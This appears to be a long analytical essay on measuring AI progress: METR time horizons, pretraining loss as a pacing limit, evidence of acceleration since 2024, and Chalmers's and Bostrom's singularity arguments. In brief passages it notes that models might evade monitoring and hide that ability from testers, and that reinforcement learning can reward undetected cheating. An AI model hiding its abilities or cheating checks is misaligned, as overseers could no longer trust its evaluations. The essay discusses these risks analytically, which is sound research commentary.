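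Longer tasks would help, but timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Lee also suspects that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt such a task.

METR has nevertheless added much longer tasks. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. However, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. If they are no more accurate than METR's earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 or 160.

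The update also includes work that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but they are ordinal, so nobody can say whether it was faster or slower than in programming. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

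Horizons in ordinary work seem to be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style figures with data OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam calculated the METR-style figures from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Naam also finds that the ratio is growing, which would mean that a doubling on METR's tasks brings less than a doubling in real work. If the ratio were constant, both horizons would double at the same rate.

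### Doubling times and the horizons themselves

A doubling time is often more reliable than the horizons it is calculated from. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (late November 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the measurements of how long people took on each task. METR treats these times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

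An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours should be 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, each is still twice the one before. The doubling time is therefore a fairly reliable description of the past, but a less reliable guide to the future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data that matched it equally well but diverged sharply beyond it.

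An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one without more data from METR. The people who complete the hardest tasks may be better programmers than those who complete the easy ones. Suppose a task recorded at one hour would take a typical programmer one hour, but a task recorded at eight hours would take 16. If the recorded horizon rose from one hour to eight in a year, it would appear to have doubled every four months, but measured in a typical programmer's hours, it would have doubled every three.

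## Whether prediction error in pretraining is a better measure than either

Horizons and benchmark scores both depend on which tasks somebody chose. Measuring pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it did not train on, requires only text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development.

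### From a sentence to a loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The tester looks up the probability of "really", the token that does come next, then repeats this for "like" and "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

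$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

where $T$ is the number of predictions and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.02. Their negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.39 and 3.91, and the loss is 2.77. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.08, with the others unchanged, would have a loss of 2.30.

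Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The two models have perplexities of about 16 and 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) that storing a token with predicted probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so likely tokens get short codes. Anyone with the same model can reproduce its predictions and decode the text. The three words above would take about 12 bits with the first model and 10 with the second, compared with 176 in an ordinary text file.

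Greene tried this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a megabyte of news published a year after their release. An uncompressed file uses 8 bits per byte, and gzip, a standard compression program, reduced this to 3.03. The smallest Qwen3 model reduced it to 0.80, and one with 14 billion parameters reduced it to 0.60. These figures leave out the model itself, and even the smallest takes up 600 megabytes, so compressing a single file this way would save no space. But the lower figures do show that the models had found many more regularities in ordinary English than gzip does.

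Some of those regularities are hard to find without something like understanding. A model that can multiply will give "408" a higher probability after "17 times 24 is" than a model that can't. But most tokens take much less reasoning to predict, and the loss averages over all of them. Suppose one token in a thousand requires difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss falls by only $\ln(90)/1000$, or 0.0045, although the model has gained an important ability.

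### Between compute and test scores

Prediction error, or loss, lies between the two usual measures because compute goes into pretraining, loss measures how well pretraining worked, and test scores measure what the finished model can do. Loss needs no correction for better pretraining methods, as a FLOP count does, because a method that makes better use of the same compute lowers loss directly. It also doesn't need harder questions every year, as a benchmark does.

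Researchers often forecast benchmark results for a large training run in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then test scores from loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores from compute without using loss. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law related training compute to accuracy on several benchmarks, and it predicted the results of larger runs better than the two-step method. Loss may therefore be unnecessary for forecasting within one training recipe. It is more useful for comparing recipes, because the same compute can give different results under different recipes.

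### Pachocki's argument and OpenAI's figures

Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, which is a much simpler process. Pachocki's earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) describes reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought." On this view, later training draws on an ability that pretraining has already created, and loss is the best available sign of how strong that ability is.

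To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and the newest models are below 0.8 (above about 45%). Most of the fall since GPT-4 came in 2026, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

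The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company kept out of the training data. The machine-learning software company Weights & Biases says OpenAI had already preferred such private code to public benchmarks when developing GPT-4.5, to avoid the contamination that affects IQ tests and many benchmarks.

Loss can also miss large gains in intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it nearly three years later. OpenAI's main models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

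Pachocki recognises this problem. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's post names four difficulties: loss misses advances outside pretraining, laboratories can't easily compare their loss values, loss is not tied to evaluations that a developer could act on, and nobody knows the minimum possible loss. That minimum affects how large an improvement looks. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.5, but half of it if the minimum were 0.7.

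Loss measures prediction error on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, but nobody has shown that equal falls in loss bring equal gains in intelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's objection that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's chart.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve and with pairs of models whose loss and capability don't match. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds many private benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

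| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking models by loss can therefore put the weaker finished model first. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, yet o3 scores 12 points higher in capability.

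The table also gives some support to Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. A defender of loss could argue that GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3's base model, but OpenAI had not yet drawn it out. Seven models can't settle this, because a proper test would give several base models the same later training and compare the results.

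In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from the loss of each base model and the release date of each finished model. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

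Loss clearly contains information about capability, but someone who tracked only loss would have missed about half of recent progress. Ivanov warns that this share may be different at the leading companies. Release date is also a proxy for everything that changes over time, including better reinforcement learning.

### Loss as a limit

Pachocki wants to use loss to slow development as well as to track it. Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. But such limits would give companies a reason to change their measured loss.

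One of Kaplan's objections is that choices in training and evaluation format can shift the loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to halve the probability of every correct token and spread the other half over thousands of unlikely ones. This would add $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the loss, more than three times the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to a loss of 0.8, usually without changing the model's first choice. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch crude cheating, but that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company changes its training objective for other reasons.

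Loss can mislead without any cheating, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case with two possible answers and a model that is always equally confident. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 75%. Its loss is

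$$-0.8 \ln 0.75 - 0.2 \ln 0.25 = 0.51$$

Another is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident, and its loss is

$$-0.85 \ln 0.99 - 0.15 \ln 0.01 = 0.70$$

The second model is more accurate but has a higher loss, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Pretraining discourages such overconfidence on familiar text. Veličković and colleagues found that a change in the kind of data was a key reason why the less accurate model had the lower loss, so the choice of test text can affect which model appears better.

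Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, which can include undetected cheating. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also point out that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods under the limit, so capability could jump if the limit were relaxed or one company broke it.

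Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result for open models also holds for the leading companies. That would still be a large effect. These objections are stronger against using loss as the only limit than against using it as one of several.

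### Why laboratories can't compare their values

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that readers can compare only the curve's shape with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units.

The units differ because each company uses its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 40-character line of code equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's probabilities add up to 12 for the whole line. The loss per token is 1.0 if a model's tokenizer cuts the line into 12 tokens, and 1.2 if it cuts the line into 10. The problem can also arise within one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, which would make the value for GPT-4 hard to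 compare with later ones.

Dividing the total bits by the length of the original text in bytes solves this part of the problem. Both models in the example need 17.3 bits for 40 bytes, or 0.43 bits per byte. Greene uses this unit to compare the Qwen3 models with gzip, which has no tokens.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed 0.60 bits per byte for news and 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. A company whose codebase is repetitive will report a lower loss than one whose codebase is varied, even if their models are equally good. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to reporting a single perplexity for a mixture of different kinds of text, and built a test that covers 546 kinds separately.

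Toby Ord, the philosopher who analysed OpenAI's inference charts, raised a related worry that if newer models train on more code, their loss on code may fall faster than their general ability rises. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of artefact explains the shape of OpenAI's curve, but notes that the company admits its test set is small. Ivanov's results are more reassuring because, after a correction for different tokenizers, they barely changed when the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous mixture. Losses on individual datasets agreed less consistently, so a single company's codebase could still give an unusual result.

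Comparing the shapes of the curves avoids some of these problems, because a change of units that affects every model equally doesn't move a sudden bend in the curve, though it does change the slope. In the example of the two tokenizers, a fall of 0.10 for one company would be a fall of 0.12 for the other. Larsen and colleagues think that an outside organisation could fairly easily create a shared dataset. The organisation would have to keep the text secret from the developers, measure every model in bits per byte, and get access to the base models, which the leading companies rarely release.

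### What to measure alongside loss

Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements and tie each limit to progress in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan would give loss a smaller role. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and it plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

Kaplan's list is better suited to finished models, because it includes what reinforcement learning adds. But measuring overall capability brings back the problem of choosing and weighting tests, and a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability from its testers. Loss is most useful before reinforcement learning begins, when there is no finished model to test yet.

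## Whether progress has sped up since 2024, according to each measure

Training compute, capability scores, time horizons and pretraining loss all cover the years since 2023. Training compute shows no speed-up, and the other three show one starting at different dates. The table collects the main estimates, most of them from Epoch AI and METR. The slopes are in different units, so only the ratios in the fourth column can be compared between rows.

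| Measure | Period | Slope before | Slope after | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5× a year | 5× a year | none reported |
| Best ECI score, all models | 2022 to 2025 | – | 1.9× the earlier slope | April 2024 |
| Best ECI score, non-reasoning and then reasoning models | 2023 to 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year (2.3×) | September 2024 |
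| METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's estimate | to 2025 | – | 1.4× the earlier slope | October 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, recent models against the older trend | 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 3.5 months (2×) | 2024 |
| WeirdML scores | to April 2026 | constant | constant | none found |
| Anthropic's internal capability score | March 2024 to October 2026 | about 15 points a year | 29 points a year (1.9×) | October 2025 |
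| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2022 to November 2026 | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year (7.1×) | February 2026 |

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizon rose 40% faster after October 2024. A dated speed-up of this kind describes a straight line with one bend:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t^*)$$

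Here $y$ is the score, $t^*$ is the date of the bend, $b$ is the slope before it and $b + c$ is the slope after it. A 90% speed-up means $c = 0.9b$. For the time horizon, $y$ is the logarithm of the horizon, so a 40% speed-up would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares curves by how well they predict the scores of later models. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models released in the next six months and recorded the error. It then added the next model and repeated the test. The eight candidate curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, $a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which goes to infinity at the date $t_0$.

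On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combined mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of separate lines rather than a single straight line. One line was for reasoning models and the other for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI also filled in the days between releases, but the broad result did not change. Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well. There is therefore good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but not of whether the speed-up happened once or is still going on.

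The trend for reasoning models has since continued at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning probably explains only part of the acceleration. The overall trend steepened in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and non-reasoning models also seem to have begun improving faster. The best non-reasoning score rose by 3.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. It then rose by 7.6 points to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 11 points a year. This comparison uses only three models, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI also warns that the effects of heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute are hard to separate because all three arrived within a few months of one another.

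The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. The three measures that showed a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

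The bends in the ECI and the time horizon also shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations that progress has sped up. Lewis suggests that a shared measurement flaw could have produced both. Such a flaw seems unlikely to explain everything, because the first reasoning models brought large gains on several older benchmarks too.

### Later estimates of the time horizon

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. It noted then that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six models supported this. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures, puts the doubling time of recent models at about 3.5 months, or growth of roughly ten times a year. That is a 100% speed-up, compared with Epoch AI's 40%. Much of the difference could come from the choice of periods, since the post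 compares the newest models with a trend that goes back to 2019. The post also plots a path on which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

The known problems with METR's time horizons do little to weaken the case for a speed-up. The timing errors that ErnestScribbler studied change the doubling time far too little to explain a fall from seven months to 3.5 months. A change in how fast METR's horizons grow should also appear in Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which follow the horizons closely.

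The horizon rose from about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or two doublings in six months. But METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to allow anything from less than one doubling to more than four, so the horizon can't reliably show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had better data on one company, Anthropic. Its staff worked there between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

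Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

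Epoch AI's public scores show much the same speed-up, without any of Anthropic's private data. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then reached 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or 24 points a year, which is almost 1.9 times as fast. The close match with METR's figure is partly luck, because the last score comes from a revised version of the index and the slopes depend on which models are compared.

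AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to wider real-world capability is uncertain. In its *Notes*, METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular programming benchmark's tests.

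### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the present rate of progress is 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would now run at about 1.18 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

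Outsiders can't check the attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help separate AI's contribution from other causes.

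Some public evidence makes the guess plausible. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in a July note that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, because the company's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In Tadepalli's formula, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55. To raise the rate from 1.18 to 1.9, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 2.4, which is close to Kwa's lower limit of two.

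But the same formula also supports a rival explanation, that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If research compute grew at that pace, its exponent of 0.45 would raise the rate of progress by a factor of $4^{0.45}$, or 1.87, in a year without any help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out compute used for experiments. However, research compute was probably growing quickly before October 2025 as well. To explain the acceleration, it would have to have started growing faster, or to have passed some point at which more experiments became especially useful.

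Whether progress has sped up has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed that threshold.

### One speed-up at each company

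The writer nostalgebraist doubts that the 2025 bend needs a new explanation. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the leading ECI scores by company. On this reading, the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, and it looked industry-wide because OpenAI's models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, and its models then took the lead.

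Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, not twice, so the industry is probably not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the first of these speed-ups, because the agents were too weak then. So nostalgebraist asks why the second could not also be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic might have adopted later.

OpenAI's public scores fit this account fairly well. They rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, or 15 points a year, and then by about 18 points a year to reach 169 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is somewhat faster but far short of a second doubling, even though OpenAI's researchers presumably had capable coding agents too.

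The timing is a weaker part of nostalgebraist's argument, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the bend that METR found. The argument holds only if the methods made little difference to the slope until Anthropic used them on a much larger scale. That is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Both causes may have contributed, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI's help sustaining it.

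Total growth can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, a chart of the industry's best test score can steepen when a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader.

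A larger model is another possible cause. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and finds that it fits a sudden jump when Mythos, a bigger class of model, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A single jump would not lastingly raise the yearly rate, and dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. But if part of the rise was a jump, the lasting acceleration is smaller than a factor of 1.9.

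Later scores should help distinguish between these explanations. A change of method would probably raise Anthropic's slope once, after which it would stay roughly constant, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. If AI's help is the main cause, and better models help more, the slope should keep rising.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

The sharpest change in the table is also the most recent. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the losses OpenAI had published for its base models, excluding one unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between about four and ten, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

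The ratio is so large partly because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. If OpenAI's pretraining had improved modestly but steadily in those years, the ratio would have been much smaller with the same models in 2026.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that the default explanation should be that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and could then use the research improvements and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. That is enough time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

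The averages support gw's explanation that the break came from a backlog of delayed work. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI's newest models are a little below 0.8. Over the whole period, the loss fell by about 0.03 a year, not far above the rate before the break. Anthropic's loss curve is also consistent with this explanation. Techkoll reports that METR sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026 too, but with a less distinct break, in part because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic therefore had less to catch up on. If the backlog explains the break, OpenAI's loss should soon start to fall more slowly. Delayed work will no longer be enough to explain the rapid fall if it lasts well into 2027.

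If Ord's worry about extra code in the training data is justified, part of the break is an artefact of the test. The tokenizer change with GPT-4o is a less likely cause, because it came almost two years before the break. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose. Anthropic's loss fell on a different dataset, which is some evidence that the improvement is real but little evidence of how large it is.

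### Why loss and capability scores disagree in 2026

If better pretraining makes models more capable, a break this sharp should also appear in capability scores, but METR finds none in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason in a note of 5 December 2026. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer or check their work. Models can use output tokens flexibly on the ECI and the MCI, so both abilities raise their scores, while loss reflects only how well they predict text.

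Suppose, with made-up figures, that better use of tokens added 12 points to OpenAI's capability score in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 they added 6 and 8 respectively. Pretraining's contribution would have quadrupled, causing a sharp break in the loss curve, but the capability score would show no break because it rose by 14 points in both years.

This fits OpenAI's earlier models, since o1 and o3 gained a great deal with almost no change in loss. But it can only be right if gains from better use of tokens slowed at about the time that pretraining improved. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved researchers and computing power from token use to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and describes its notes in general as rough and unpolished. Testing it would mean giving every model the same limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right,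 scores under that limit should show a clearer break in 2026.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by early November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. One release is too little to establish a new trend, and the revision of the index could account for some of the extra 6 points. Still, a moderate speed-up in 2026 would be hard to detect from so few scores, while even a moderate improvement in OpenAI's loss is easy to notice because it followed a stall before 2026.

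### Whether the fastest growth is already over

Ge and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that AI capabilities follow an S-curve and that the fastest growth had already passed. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and placed its midpoint in June 2025. A standard S-curve is again the logistic function, with time in place of capability. It rises fastest at its midpoint, where it has reached half its ceiling, and then adds less each month.

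Later time horizons do not fit this date. GPT-5, released two months after the proposed midpoint, had a horizon of two to three hours. If the curve was at about that height near its midpoint, it would level off at about twice that, or four to six hours. Six months later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its range was 5 hours. Since then, models such as GPT-6 Astra have completed tasks that METR estimates would take a person about a week, or 40 working hours. Those estimates are rough, but they would have to be at least seven times too high for the tasks to take less than six hours.

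The ECI gives a separate check on whether progress is following an S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve is symmetrical, so it should rise as fast 17 months after its midpoint as it did 17 months before. Growth in November 2026 should therefore resemble growth in January 2024. The best ECI score rose from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, but by about 11.5 points between June and November 2026.

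These results are evidence against an S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, but not against one with a later midpoint. An S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential when it is far below its ceiling, and small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

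## Whether growth in the chosen measure supports a singularity

A curve fitted to past progress can't show whether growth will continue or level off, so the case for a singularity depends on an argument about what drives the growth. Good argued that better machines design better machines. Chalmers and Bostrom turned this into claims about quantities, which require measuring how much machines differ in intelligence, not just ranking them.

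### Chalmers's premise and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers's crucial assumption is that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 73rd machine would then be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

"10% more intelligent" makes sense only on a ratio scale, and Chalmers's premise needs such a scale for design ability as well. On an interval scale, he could say only that each generation adds at least a fixed number of points. With a ranking alone, he could say only that each system can design a better one, and the improvements might become so small that machines never got far past the human level. The premise also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each took a year, the thousandfold increase would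 take 73 years.

As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says a small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design ability, not intelligence. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability. But Thorstad doubts that Turing's machines had any design ability. He also doubts that Turing's lead over an average person was small, which nobody can settle without a unit of design ability.

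Bostrom's ratio is optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence). It requires at least an interval scale, because a unit of intelligence must be the same size at every level. Bostrom also assumes that a system contributes to the design effort in proportion to its intelligence, which requires a ratio scale.

According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, Bostrom inferred from the history of hardware and software that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months, and that recalcitrance therefore falls as the inverse of the system's power. The steps are easy to reconstruct. If a constant human effort of 1 doubles intelligence $I$ every 18 months, then $dI/dt = kI$, where $k = \ln 2/18$ per month, and recalcitrance must be $1/(kI)$. Once the system adds an effort of its own equal to $I$,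 the total effort is $1 + I$ and

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI(1+I)$$

Starting from $I = 1$, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, the same figures that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom.

The result depends on treating each doubling of computing power as a doubling of intelligence. If each doubling instead adds one unit of intelligence, constant human effort adds one unit every 18 months, recalcitrance is constant, and $dI/dt = (1+I)/18$. Intelligence then reaches 4.4 after 18 months and never becomes infinite. The two forecasts differ in more than their units because they rest on different assumptions about how much research a system with a given amount of computing power can do.

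### Thorstad's objection

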